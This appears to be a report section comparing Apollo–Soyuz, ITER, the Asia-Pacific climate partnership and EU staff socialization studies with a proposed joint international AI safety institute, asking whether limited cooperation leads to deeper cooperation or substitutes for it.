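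Fusion research was slow, so no country risked falling far behind while it waited for its partners, and an 18-month dispute over a site was only a nuisance. If a shared AI laboratory lost 18 months at the start, private companies could get several generations of models ahead of it. Delay can also do harm if countries depend on a single project. Asia Times' *ITER fiasco will accelerate the progress of fusion* (2023), a critical commentary, complains that the United States and the European Union came to treat ITER as a substitute for national programmes and used it as an excuse to cut work on other kinds of reactor. People who want to slow AI down might welcome similar cuts, but a government that feared losing the race would keep its own programme going.

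Fusion and AI seem most alike in their cost, but the cost puts pressure on different countries. In the 1980s, even the superpowers were unwilling to pay for the next tokamak alone. Companies in the two leading AI countries can still afford the largest training runs, so the cost mainly encourages smaller powers to pool their resources, as seven European governments now plan to do. The United States and China would need another reason to pool theirs, such as fear of an accident.

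If they found one, a joint institute could help by having plans ready, but it would have to keep revising them. INTOR's figures were still useful to ITER's designers many years later, whereas a plan for a frontier training run could be out of date within a year.

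## US–Soviet space cooperation from Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews shook hands in orbit. In *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the flight, Ezell and Ezell (1978) wondered whether it would prove "a stepping stone, plateau, or pinnacle" of international cooperation. The two countries had given the rescue of stranded astronauts as their reason for working together, and in the 1990s the United States and Russia began building a space station together. It is unclear whether the safety work led to the station, because nearly twenty years separate the two projects and the US and Soviet governments had no general agreement on space cooperation from 1982 to 1987.

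### Small projects and the idea of rescue

Talks began in New York in March 1962 between Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By 8 June they had agreed on three projects: sharing weather-satellite data, mapping the Earth's magnetic field, and bouncing radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite. None of these required either side to show the other its rockets. Even so, according to NASA's history, a presidential order during the Cuban missile crisis that October froze the agreement until the crisis was settled.

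The results were meagre. In the Echo II tests of 1964, signals went only one way, from England to a Soviet observatory, and the Soviet side supplied no radar data. According to NASA's history, Dryden told Congress in 1965 that the work was "limited coordination" and not true cooperation, because the Soviets had ignored every proposal that would have exposed their hardware. *The Legacy of the Apollo-Soyuz Test Project* (Nicogossian and Campbell, 2023) notes that President Kennedy's suggestion of a joint Moon programme, made at the United Nations in September 1963, also went unanswered.

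The American Moon landing of July 1969 ended the race and made it possible to propose a larger joint project. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, wanted to stop using the Soviet threat to justify his agency's budget. He invited Soviet scientists to contribute instruments to a Mars mission, but they declined. A committee of US agencies then suggested cooperating on astronaut safety, which would benefit both countries. With compatible docking equipment, either country could rescue the other's crew.

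Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, raised the idea of docking US and Soviet spacecraft in Moscow in May 1970. He told his hosts about *Marooned*, a Hollywood film he had recently seen in which a cosmonaut brings oxygen to a stranded American. By his account in NASA's history, they showed "visible and distinct shock" that an American film would make a cosmonaut the hero. In September the Soviet Academy agreed to talks on docking.

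Rescue suited both governments because their engineers had to agree only on a docking ring, radio links and flight procedures, and could keep the rest of their designs to themselves. The danger was also real. In June 1971 three cosmonauts died on their way home from Salyut 1, the first space station, and some Americans feared that long flights had an unknown lethal effect. Morgan's *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, a chronology of the period, records that the Soviets told NASA with unprecedented frankness that the capsule had lost its air. A joint AI safety institute would depend on its members sharing similarly embarrassing information.

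The governments paid for a flight for reasons other than safety. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted a visible symbol of détente, their policy of easing tension with Moscow. Kissinger told NASA to propose an early docking. NASA also wanted a joint mission to keep its Apollo workforce together, because it expected to fly no astronauts between 1974 and the Space Shuttle's first test flight, then planned for 1978.

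### Building a common docking system

NASA engineers flew to Moscow in October 1970, and the two sides set up three joint working groups. Existing docking systems put a probe on one spacecraft and a socket on the other, so two craft with the same half could not join. Caldwell Johnson of NASA had designed a "neuter" system in which both spacecraft carried matching rings. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromiatnikov, presented his own version in November 1971. It used gears and motors to absorb the shock of contact, rather than Johnson's hydraulics, and had three guide fingers rather than four, so the teams had to compromise on the parts that met.

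Apollo was originally meant to dock with a Salyut station. That would have required a Salyut with two docking ports, which existed only as a design according to RussianSpaceWeb, and in April 1972 the Soviets offered a Soyuz instead. On 24 May, Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a five-year agreement on cooperation in space. The *Agreement of cooperation* (1972) commits the two countries to develop compatible docking systems "in order to enhance the safety" of crewed flight.

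The flight then displaced the longer-term work it was supposed to test. In an April 1973 memorandum that Morgan quotes, Johnson complained that both governments "immediately discontinued discussion of systems for future spacecraft" once they had approved the joint mission. NASA was designing the Shuttle, the first spacecraft it had promised to make compatible, and put forward proposals that October. The Soviets promised a reply by June 1974, then postponed it to September, and then indefinitely.

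Apollo–Soyuz demonstrated a way to rescue crews, but neither country could use it afterward. Rescue would have needed common equipment on the spacecraft that each country flew regularly. Apollo never flew again after 1975, and NASA later cancelled the Shuttle's planned docking system. Because the lost capability was a safety measure, this is some of the clearest evidence in the project's history for the substitute hypothesis.

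Christopher Kraft, the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, wrote in his foreword to Ezell and Ezell that only about 100 Americans and at most 200 Soviet managers, engineers, pilots and technicians ever met each other. Kraft also answered critics who called the project a technological giveaway. He wrote that published descriptions and factory tours would not enable anyone to copy either spacecraft, because building one took years of small steps and an experienced workforce. Supporters of a joint AI laboratory could not offer the same reassurance about a model's weights, which can be copied directly.

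### The gap after 1975

NASA considered a second Apollo–Soyuz mission for 1977. According to *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), its planners estimated the cost at $104.7 million, or $129.7 million with a backup spacecraft. But NASA wanted to use the Apollo simulator's space for its Shuttle simulators, and the second mission never flew.

In 1974 Kraft drew up a more ambitious plan, in which the Shuttle would dock with a Soviet spacecraft in 1980, carry a Soviet module into orbit in 1983, and later help attach Soviet modules to an American station. His colleague John Yardley suggested that the Soviets launch the heavy core of a joint station and the Shuttle deliver the smaller parts. In May 1977 the two governments renewed their agreement for another five years and planned a first docking between the Shuttle and a Salyut station for 1981. Working groups met in Moscow that November, and the Soviets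 sent NASA technical data on Salyut 6.

Up to this point, events had gone much as Haas would have predicted. Experts who had come to know one another through a limited project were asking for a larger one. But President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried about the transfer of American technology, and others in the administration were concerned about Soviet human rights abuses. In September 1978 NASA announced that it had postponed the larger project indefinitely. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended it, and in April 1982 President Reagan let the space agreement itself expire in protest at Soviet pressure on Poland.

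American and Soviet biologists kept working together. Soviet research satellites carried American life-science experiments from November 1975, and one flew in December 1983, twenty months after the agreement had lapsed. In 1984 Congress passed a resolution calling on Reagan to renew the agreement. The foreign ministers signed a new one in April 1987, after the 1985 Geneva summit had revived cooperation on fusion. The new agreement listed 16 projects and created five working groups, all in science. Unlike the 1972 and 1977 agreements, it did not mention a joint crewed flight.

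### Money, missiles and a station in trouble

One of the new groups, on space biology and medicine, met in the Soviet city of Kislovodsk in December 1989. Its members informally discussed flying an American astronaut to the Soviet space station Mir and a Soviet cosmonaut on the Shuttle. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to such an exchange in July 1991. Joint crewed flight was therefore back on the agenda five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and the collapse then changed its scale.

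| Date | Agreement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Bush and Gorbachev | One American on Mir for up to six months, and one cosmonaut on the Shuttle |
| June and October 1992 | US and Russian governments, then their space agencies | A Shuttle docking with Mir |
| September 1993 | Vice President Gore and Prime Minister Chernomyrdin | Up to two years of American time on Mir, as the first phase of a joint station |
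| December 1993 | The same two | Up to ten Shuttle flights to Mir, and a station with Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian contributions |
| June 1994 | NASA and the Russian Space Agency | A $400 million contract, with about $305 million for the Mir phase and $95 million for early station work |

Russia needed the money because its government could no longer support the space industry it had inherited. The rouble collapsed in October 1994, four months after the agencies signed the contract. American payments came to about $100 million a year until 1997, according to NASA's final report on the Mir phase. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) put NASA's total purchases from Russia in fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million.

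Washington was also paying to keep Russian engineers at home. OTA argued that unemployed specialists might go abroad and help other states develop weapons of mass destruction. This gave American officials who cared little about space a reason to support the programme. They had no such reason in the 1970s, when the worry was that the Soviets would learn too much from NASA.

The American station was in trouble too. In January 1984, Reagan had called for NASA to build one within a decade. By 1993 no part of it was in orbit, President Clinton had ordered a cheaper design, and in June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Russian participation gave the station a foreign-policy purpose and useful hardware. The plan NASA sent to the White House in September 1993 relied on Russian tugs for propulsion and Soyuz spacecraft as lifeboats. In November the planners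 merged the American design with Mir-2, Russia's planned next station.

### From Mir to 2026

Sergei Krikalev became the first cosmonaut to fly on the Shuttle in February 1994. Norman Thagard reached Mir on a Soyuz in March 1995, and the Shuttle *Atlantis* docked with the station that June. By June 1998 Shuttles had docked with Mir nine times, and seven Americans had lived there.

The agencies treated these flights as practice for the larger station, and they learned about each other's methods and weaknesses. In 1995 Energia, the company that ran Mir, demanded extra money before it would let an American use a furnace on board, then accepted that the contract already covered it. In February 1997 an oxygen canister caught fire. In June a cargo ship hit the station and depressurized a module that housed American experiments. A House committee had already voted to make NASA certify that Mir was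 as safe as NASA's own spacecraft. After the collision, NASA sent two more astronauts to live on Mir.

The International Space Station dates from 1998. Its members planned it when relations were good, but the partnership has continued as relations worsened, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, announced that Russia and the United States would operate the station through 2030, two years longer than they had agreed the previous summer (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)). In November they extended their agreement to carry each other's crew members, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

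The partnership may soon shrink, though. Air leaks on the ageing station have strained relations, and the two governments have jointly planned to wind down flights in late 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the July talks also covered technical standards that both countries could use on their own future stations. After decades of sharing a station, they are again discussing compatible equipment for separate ones, much as they did in 1970.

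### What Apollo–Soyuz contributed

The docking system is the most concrete link between 1975 and the 1990s. NASA had stopped all work on docking by the end of the 1970s, but Syromiatnikov continued because the Soviet Union was developing its own shuttle, Buran. He turned his Apollo–Soyuz design "inside out", as he put it, by moving the guides inward, which made the joint stronger and left room for a wider tunnel. Mir had a port of this type. NASA engineers went to Moscow to examine the mechanism three weeks after the June 1992 agreement, and the 1994 contract included versions of it for Mir and the new station.

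Without this system the Shuttle could probably still have docked with Mir, but NASA would have had to design and test another one first. The equipment survived because one country wanted it for a national programme, not because a joint body preserved it.

Some personal ties lasted as well. Thomas Stafford represented Nixon at the funeral of the Salyut 1 crew in 1971 and commanded the Apollo spacecraft in 1975. In 1985 all five members of the Apollo–Soyuz crews appeared at a tenth-anniversary symposium that called for joint exploration of Mars. In 1994 Stafford became chairman of the task force that reviewed the Shuttle–Mir dockings, and the following year he led a team to Russia to check their safety. But this handful of people could not persuade either government to fly together while relations were bad.

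Apollo–Soyuz made the International Space Station slightly easier to start, but did not cause it. If the 1975 flight had been enough to bring about deeper cooperation, the Shuttle would have docked with a Salyut station in the early 1980s, when the plans, the experts and a signed agreement were all in place. Governments chose to cooperate in 1993 because of the Soviet collapse and NASA's budget, and those reasons would have applied without the earlier flight. Apollo–Soyuz supplied a docking system and a few trusted advisers, which probably affected the speed of the Shuttle–Mir programme more than whether the countries joined forces at all.

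The less famous scientific work may have mattered as much. Dryden and Blagonravov had agreed in 1964 to publish joint volumes on space biology and medicine. The satellite experiments kept specialists in that field in contact through the worst years of US–Soviet relations, and in 1989 their working group raised the idea of exchanging crews. Morgan judges that the scientific links in the 1987 agreement prepared the way for the later crewed missions. The work was cheap and had little military value, so governments had less reason to stop it. A joint AI safety institute that limited itself to work such as test methods might survive a political crisis for the same reasons.

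The conditions of the 1990s are a poor guide to relations between the United States and China. The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station when Russia was no longer a superpower competitor and needed American money. China is neither poor nor collapsing, and its AI companies compete directly with American ones.

### The American restriction on work with China

In April 2011 Congress blocked even the first steps towards cooperation with China. Section 1340 of that year's budget law, reproduced in *NASA Banned from Working in China* (Wallace, 2011), forbade NASA and the White House science office to use their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". The ban also covered planning such work and dealing with Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote the provision, objected that China's army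 ran its space programme. A visit to China by NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, had troubled him, and he complained that officials had told Congress very little about the agreements under discussion.

Congress has kept the restriction, now known as the Wolf Amendment, in force. Projects that include other countries are generally allowed, according to Caltech's staff guidance, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. NASA can also hold some bilateral meetings if it tells Congress 30 days ahead that they will not harm national security or economic interests. Bolden used this exception to meet the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2013. But Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* that people avoid permitted contacts because they are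 unsure what the ban covers.

The law affected work as harmless as anything Dryden and Blagonravov had agreed on. NASA and China had cooperated since 1997 on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013) reports that they suspended that work in 2011 and were only resuming it two years later. American biologists, by contrast, kept flying experiments on Soviet satellites after Reagan let the space agreement expire.

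The United States and China might never have shared a station even without the amendment, since China was outside the international station long before 2011 and has since built its own. But the amendment removed the chance to have experts and tested equipment ready if relations improved. It is also harder to undo than Carter's or Reagan's decisions, because a president cannot lift it alone. If today's US–China talks on AI ever produced a joint safety institute, Congress could stop American agencies from working with it by adding a paragraph to a spending bill. An institute with several other member states would be safer from a ban written like Wolf's, which is a practical reason to include them.

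## Climate technology partnerships and binding emission limits

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialized countries. It came into force in February 2005 without the United States or Australia. That July, those two countries and four others announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, whose members would cooperate on cleaner technology but accept no limits. Critics suspected that its founders wanted it to replace the protocol.

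The partnership is a useful test of the substitute hypothesis because governments offered mild cooperation at the same time as a much harder commitment. The harder commitment was a limit on emissions rather than a shared development project, so the nearest AI parallel is a choice between a joint safety institute and a treaty restricting frontier training. Of the pooled projects described earlier, the case is most relevant to those that include such a restriction, like MAGIC.

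### Members, money and projects

The founding members were Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Canada joined in October 2007. Yu (2019) notes in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* that the members accounted for more than half of the world's economy, population and energy use. Their charter contained no emission targets, deadlines or penalties.

Ministers launched the partnership in Sydney in January 2006 and created eight task forces, in which officials and companies chose projects together. Three dealt with energy supply: cleaner fossil fuels, renewable energy, and power generation and transmission. The other five dealt with aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining and steel.

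The partnership had little money. A US government fact sheet, *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006), lists $52 million in proposed American funding for fiscal year 2007. The seven governments together committed about $200 million, including $65 million from the United States. By October 2009 ministers had endorsed 175 projects, so the average project could have received just over $1 million. An independent review found that a lack of money was a major barrier even for the 22 "flagship" projects.

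The climate policy scholars Jeffrey McGee and Ros Taplin found that only 5 per cent of the first projects involved researching, demonstrating or deploying technology. Most collected information, set standards or trained people. For example, Japanese experts carried out six assessments in the Chinese and Indian steel industries. More than 1,500 researchers and engineers took part in a cement project's training and workshops, but according to Yu, nobody measured whether cement companies improved as a result.

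An Australian government research bureau estimated that if the partnership's technologies also spread to other regions, global emissions in 2050 could be about 23 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. The political scientist Robyn Eckersley pointed out that emissions would still more than double.

### What the American and Australian governments said about Kyoto

Down To Earth's *Complementing Kyoto* reports that the US and Australian governments objected that Kyoto's limits would hurt their economies. They also presented the partnership as an improvement on the protocol. Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, called the partnership's focus on technology a "better way" to deal with climate change. Australia's environment minister, Ian Campbell, called Kyoto a "failure in terms of saving the climate".

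In the official vision statement, the members were more cautious, promising that the partnership would "complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". Citing remarks by the Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, Yu thinks the founders chose this wording to attract countries such as Japan. Japan, the last of the six to join, had its own Kyoto target, and American officials had worried that it would ask the partnership to adopt emission targets.

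### Did it complement Kyoto or compete with it?

McGee and Taplin (2006), in *The Asia-Pacific partnership on clean development and climate*, compared the founders' speeches with the partnership's vision statement. They noticed that in the statement, the members said the partnership would be "consistent with" the 1992 UN climate convention, which contains no binding limits, but said only that it would "complement" the Kyoto Protocol. That wording left the members free to act inconsistently with the protocol. It is good evidence of which options the founders wanted to keep, but it cannot show what effect the partnership had.

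McGee and Taplin's later work on the UN negotiations comes closer to showing an effect. They found that Japan used the partnership's approach at the 2007 Bali conference to argue for industry-by-industry targets as an alternative to binding national ones. In *The Asia‐Pacific Partnership* (Taplin and McGee, 2010), they described the partnership as a model opposed to Kyoto.

Kellow (2010), in *Is the Asia‐Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, reached the opposite conclusion by judging Kyoto on its results. Important countries had never accepted limits, and some that had were not making the cuts. Kellow thought a small group responsible for over half of global emissions was a useful way forward because its members could come to understand each other.

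Kellow's argument matters for the substitute hypothesis because a partnership can do little damage to a treaty that is already failing. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) cites an estimate that even Europe's emissions trading system, one of the best-known binding schemes, cut emissions by only 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016. But a treaty with poor early results can still be worth protecting if governments might strengthen it later.

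Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and van Asselt (2009), in *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on the partnership, expected that it would be hard to trace any particular emission cut to the partnership. Van Asselt later argued that treaties and smaller initiatives both have value and that governments should concentrate on connecting them (Davis, 2012, *Q&A*).

Kyoto limited only the emissions of industrialized countries, whereas the partnership gave all its members the same formal status. Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and McGee concluded that this weakened the idea that rich and poor countries should have formally different obligations. Weakening that idea may have harmed Kyoto but helped a later agreement, because the United States was more willing to join a system in which China and India also had commitments.

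### What the members did next

The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, four years before the partnership, so the partnership cannot have caused the rejection. At most it made the rejection easier to defend, though Senator John McCain, a Republican, called the partnership "a nice little public relations ploy". When President Obama took office in 2009, his administration made a new global climate agreement its main aim.

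Australia provides the best evidence against a lasting substitute effect. The Labor Party won the November 2007 election, and the new prime minister, Kevin Rudd, ratified Kyoto in December, less than two years after the Sydney launch. If the partnership had satisfied voters who wanted action on climate change, Labor would have gained little from promising to ratify. Australia also stayed in the partnership, so the two commitments were compatible. The partnership may still have relieved some pressure on the previous government, an effect that opinion experiments are better suited to detecting.

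Japan provides the strongest case that the partnership substituted for binding limits. Its powerful economy ministry and its main business federation preferred voluntary measures to Kyoto's limits, and the partnership gave them a working example to cite. The ministry also hosted the steel and cement task forces, so it had a direct interest in continuing the partnership. In 2010 Japan announced that it would not accept a new target after Kyoto's first period ended.

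However, the economy ministry's objections predated the partnership. One of its committees had criticized Kyoto in 2004, and Japanese companies' main complaint was that their American and Chinese competitors faced no limits, which would have been true without the partnership. In 2008 Japan also set a goal of cutting its emissions by 60 to 80 per cent by 2050 and started a trial of emissions trading, which suggests the government did not think technology projects were enough. The partnership probably strengthened one side of an existing argument in Tokyo without deciding it.

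Canada had accepted a Kyoto target but was far from meeting it when it joined the partnership. It announced its withdrawal from the protocol in December 2011, eight months after the partnership closed. Canada therefore did not need the partnership as cover for leaving.

On this evidence, the partnership was a weak substitute for binding limits. One reason may be that a few workshops and factory visits were unlikely to persuade many people that governments had dealt with climate change. A well-funded AI safety institute with impressive results could be a more convincing alternative to a treaty, so the partnership's failure to displace Kyoto is only limited reassurance.

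### Later partnerships and Mission Innovation

The United States ended the partnership in April 2011, leaving many projects unfinished. The work of the cement, steel and power task forces passed to a new body under the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum the Obama administration had launched in July 2010. In a 2011 survey of private-sector participants, 88 per cent of respondents were willing to continue their successful projects without the partnership, though they had all previously chosen to take part in it.

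In Schmitter's terms this was spill-around, since the work spread to separate bodies with no more authority than the partnership. Yu traces several later groups, including a forum of major economies that President Bush started in 2007, partly to the partnership's methods. Yu also suggests that the partnership helped prepare China to join some of the Clean Energy Ministerial's programmes, but acknowledges that direct evidence is lacking. None of these groups set binding limits on emissions.

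Like the partnership, the Clean Energy Ministerial was voluntary, but governments used it differently. It concentrates on helping officials write energy policy, and its advice centre has answered more than 160 requests from nearly 80 countries. Its organizers described it as a step towards the 2015 climate conference in Paris. The Obama administration wanted a global agreement, so it had no reason to present the ministerial as an alternative to one.

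Mission Innovation linked research more closely to a treaty. Twenty governments, including the United States, China and India, launched it on 30 November 2015, the first day of the Paris conference. They promised to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. Less than two weeks later, the conference adopted the Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own emission target.

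The same governments supported Mission Innovation and the Paris Agreement at one conference, so critics had little reason to see Mission Innovation as a way of avoiding the agreement. It is a less demanding test than the partnership, though, because governments had less reason to avoid an agreement that does not legally oblige them to achieve the targets they set. States founding a joint AI safety institute could still copy the timing by announcing the institute together with a date for talks on deeper cooperation.

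There is better evidence that research agreements lead to more joint research. *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, an OECD paper, used patents from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 to study "Implementing Agreements", under which governments cooperate on particular energy technologies. Membership had a significant effect on how often inventors from different countries patented together. The paper estimates that extending membership to more countries would increase joint inventions by about 90 per cent for wind power and fuel cells, and by more for solar power and carbon capture. Some of the effect may arise because countries join agreements in fields where their researchers already work together. The findings give some support to the idea that joint AI safety research would create wider research ties, which a pooled project would need, but they do not show that governments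 would go on to share control of anything.

### Four types of technology agreement

*International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change* (De Coninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) sorts such agreements into four types and assesses what each could do for the climate. The AI examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type | Climate example | Likely effect on emissions by itself | Possible AI counterpart |
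|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge and coordinating research | Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum | Limited | Governments exchange test methods |
| Joint research, development and demonstration | ITER | Limited | A joint safety institute |
| Technology transfer | Global Environment Facility | Limited unless spending is large | Leading states give others access to safe models |
| Standards, mandates and incentives | Fuel-economy standards for cars | Potentially large within one sector | Members require companies to use a particular safeguard |

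Research alone has a limited effect because it gives companies no direct reason to use what researchers invent. A tax or limit on emissions gives them that reason, but it does not fully reward inventors whose ideas other companies copy. De Coninck and colleagues therefore preferred to combine technology agreements with limits on emissions.

They also gave an argument that favours the stepping-stone hypothesis. Governments cannot credibly promise today to impose very strict emission limits decades from now, because their successors may find the cost too high. If research makes clean technology much cheaper, later governments can credibly adopt stricter limits. A joint AI safety institute might likewise make stricter limits on dangerous models credible by reducing what developers lose when they comply.

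### When joint research makes later cuts self-enforcing

In economists' models, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining. Emission limits usually fail this test, because each country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own.

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, Barrett (2006) asked whether countries could avoid the free-rider problem by jointly developing a new technology. Suppose each country that adopts the technology pays a cost *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *c* is greater than 1, no country will adopt it alone, even when all would be better off if everyone did. Countries may be willing to pay for the research, but each would still prefer the others to bear the cost of adoption.

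Barrett concluded that focusing on breakthrough technologies generally does not help. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile for each user as others adopt it, as telephones did. Once enough countries have adopted such a technology, the rest have their own reasons to adopt it too.

Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010), in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?*, were more optimistic because they changed one assumption. In their model, the cost of adopting the technology, *c*(*M*), falls as total research spending, *M*, rises. At some level of spending, *M̄*, the cost may reach 1, and every country then adopts the technology out of self-interest.

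If *N* countries split the research cost *M̄* equally, each gains *N* − 1 − *M̄*/*N*. They can sustain this without a treaty if *M̄* is no more than *N*(*N* − 1). If *M̄* is higher, the only stable treaty is just large enough for its members to break even, and it achieves very little.

Hoel and de Zeeuw's numerical example has 20 countries and an adoption cost of 225/*M*, where *M* is research spending. Spending 225 on research therefore reduces the adoption cost to 1.

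| Arrangement | Research spending | Countries that adopt | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate fully | 67 | 20 | 13.29 |
| No treaty, with research shared equally | 225 | 20 | 7.75 |
| Treaty among 16 countries | 60 | 16 | 10.00 |
| Treaty among 10 countries | 47 | 10 | 5.26 |

Full cooperation is best but unstable, because a country that left would benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. The largest stable treaty has 16 members, which gain 8.5 each, while the four outsiders gain 16 each. If a member left, the remaining 15 would gain only about 7.25 each by continuing. They would do better to dissolve the treaty and return to the arrangement without one, which gives every country 7.75. The country that left would therefore get less than the 8.5 it had as a member.

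The threat to dissolve the treaty works only if countries expect the research to go ahead without one. The model has another possible outcome, in which no country pays for any research. If countries expected that outcome, the 15 remaining members would keep the treaty after one left, since 7.25 is better than nothing, so a country would gain by leaving. Only the ten-country treaty would then be stable. The model also treats all countries as identical and assumes that members cannot leave once the research is done. Neither assumption fits the United States and China very well.

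Governments need some other means of enforcement for technologies that remain expensive to adopt. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must make countries both join and comply, and that Kyoto needed more than tighter limits. He thought trade restrictions might achieve both but could lack credibility and legitimacy, so he recommended separate, linked agreements on different parts of the problem. His more recent work favours technology standards that apply to a whole industry worldwide.

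A joint AI safety institute would face the same divide between cheap and expensive measures. If it found a safeguard that cost developers less than the accidents it prevented in their own products, they would adopt it without a treaty. But if a safeguard required them to delay a new model by six months, each developer would want its rivals to wait while it went ahead. Governments could use the institute's research to decide what to require, but they would still need an agreement to enforce it.

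## Studies of officials seconded to international organizations

In the historical cases, a few people, such as Evgenii Velikhov in fusion and Thomas Stafford in space, linked an earlier joint project to a later one. Haas expected officials in general to shift their loyalties towards joint bodies. Researchers have tested this mainly at the European Commission, the EU's executive, by questioning its permanent staff and the national officials seconded to it.

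### How a posting might change someone

Socialization is political scientists' term for the process by which people take on a group's norms. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* distinguishes three ways it can happen: strategic calculation, role playing, and normative suasion (persuasion). Each would have a different effect on, say, a British official who spends three years at a joint AI safety institute.

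A British official seconded to a joint institute might support its policies out of calculation, because her manager there will write her next reference. That support should fade when the manager no longer matters to her career. Her ministry in London also has a say in her career, so calculation could equally make her cautious about offending it. She might instead play a role, testing a British company's model as strictly as any other because that is what testers do, without asking whether she agrees. Or her colleagues might persuade her that governments ought to test models jointly. She would be likely to argue for joint testing after returning to London only if they had persuaded her.

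Daily contact makes role playing and persuasion more likely. It also means the official will know whom to call at the institute and how its tests work, whatever she comes to believe.

### Permanent staff at the Commission

The European Commission should be the international body most likely to socialize its staff, because it is unusually independent of governments and its rules require officials to serve only the Union's interests. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed its most senior permanent officials and received 105 replies in 1996 and 93 in 2002. Across 13 policy areas, support for moving decisions to the European level averaged 65 per cent among officials and 53 per cent among citizens.

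Working at the Commission explained little of this difference. Hooghe measured support for supranational government on a seven-point scale and found that each extra year of service was associated with an increase of only 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, a neutral official would need 71 years to become a mild supporter. An official's home country mattered much more. Officials from federal countries such as Germany and Belgium, where different levels of government already share power, were the most supportive.

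Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30, however, support rose by 0.077 points per year of service, so the same change would take about 13 years. A joint institute that hired young researchers permanently might therefore change its staff's outlook more than one that borrowed experienced officials.

Hooghe also found that self-interest influenced officials' views on some questions more than others. Socialization, most of which had happened outside the Commission, explained more of their support for supranational government than self-interest did. The two mattered about equally for officials' views on whether the Commission should set the EU's agenda. Self-interest dominated only on whether the Commission should be free of national influence, which affects promotions because governments expect a share of the top posts. In 1996 officials' answers to that question depended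 mainly on whether they stood to gain from national quotas and connections.

Researchers disagree about how much working in Brussels socializes the national delegates who negotiate there for their governments. According to Hooghe, Jan Beyers found that delegates to the EU Council's working groups take their cues mainly from home. Jeffrey Lewis found more socialization among the ambassadors who prepare ministers' decisions. These ambassadors follow shared rules about which arguments are acceptable and, without giving up their national identity, have come to see themselves as responsible for reaching agreement as well as for defending their country.

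In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018) followed the same permanent officials over time, whereas the studies above looked at people at one point in their careers. They believe they were the first to do this in an international organization. They used two anonymous surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014, and identified 165 people who had answered both by matching respondents on age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry.

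Between the surveys, the Commission split or merged several departments, mostly without consulting their staff. Murdoch and colleagues reasoned that if steady work in an international body makes people more internationalist, an unexpected reorganization should interrupt the process. They measured internationalism by asking whether the commissioners should become the EU's government and whether member states should remain its central players.

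On a five-point scale, officials in undisturbed departments moved 0.16 points towards the internationalist position, and those in reorganized departments moved 0.16 points away from it. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the difference between them is. Women and people who had joined after the age of 30 accounted for most of that difference. The average change across all 165 officials was less than a tenth of a point in six years.

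The result is the best evidence that an international body can change its staff's views, but it may have another explanation. Commissioners ordered the reorganizations, so officials who resented the changes may have become less supportive of giving commissioners more power. Their shift would then reflect discontent with management and have little to do with loyalty to Europe. Murdoch and colleagues also warn that unhappy officials may have been more likely to answer the second survey, which would exaggerate the effect.

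### Secondees during and after their posting

The High Authority, the body at the centre of Haas's theory, began in 1952 with mostly seconded staff. Its first president, Jean Monnet, wanted a flexible group of experts on loan from governments. Secondees are now a minority. In 2007 the Commission had 1,132 of them and 11,263 permanent policy officials.

A secondment to the European Commission lasts up to four years. The home employer keeps paying the official's salary and expects the official back, but during the posting the official must work only for the Commission and take no instructions from home. *The Compound Machinery of Government*, by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, draws on surveys of 72 mostly Nordic secondees, 46 Dutch secondees and 51 Dutch officials whose postings had ended, and on interviews with 50 current and former secondees. The two Dutch groups answered the same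 questions about loyalty, so comparing their answers gives some idea of what happens to officials' loyalties after they go home.

| Very or fairly strong loyalty to | Current Dutch secondees | Former Dutch secondees |
|---|---|---|
| The EU system as a whole | 63% | 70% |
| The Commission as a whole | 70% | 42% |
| Their Commission department | 96% | 48% |
| Their ministry at home | 73% | 77% |
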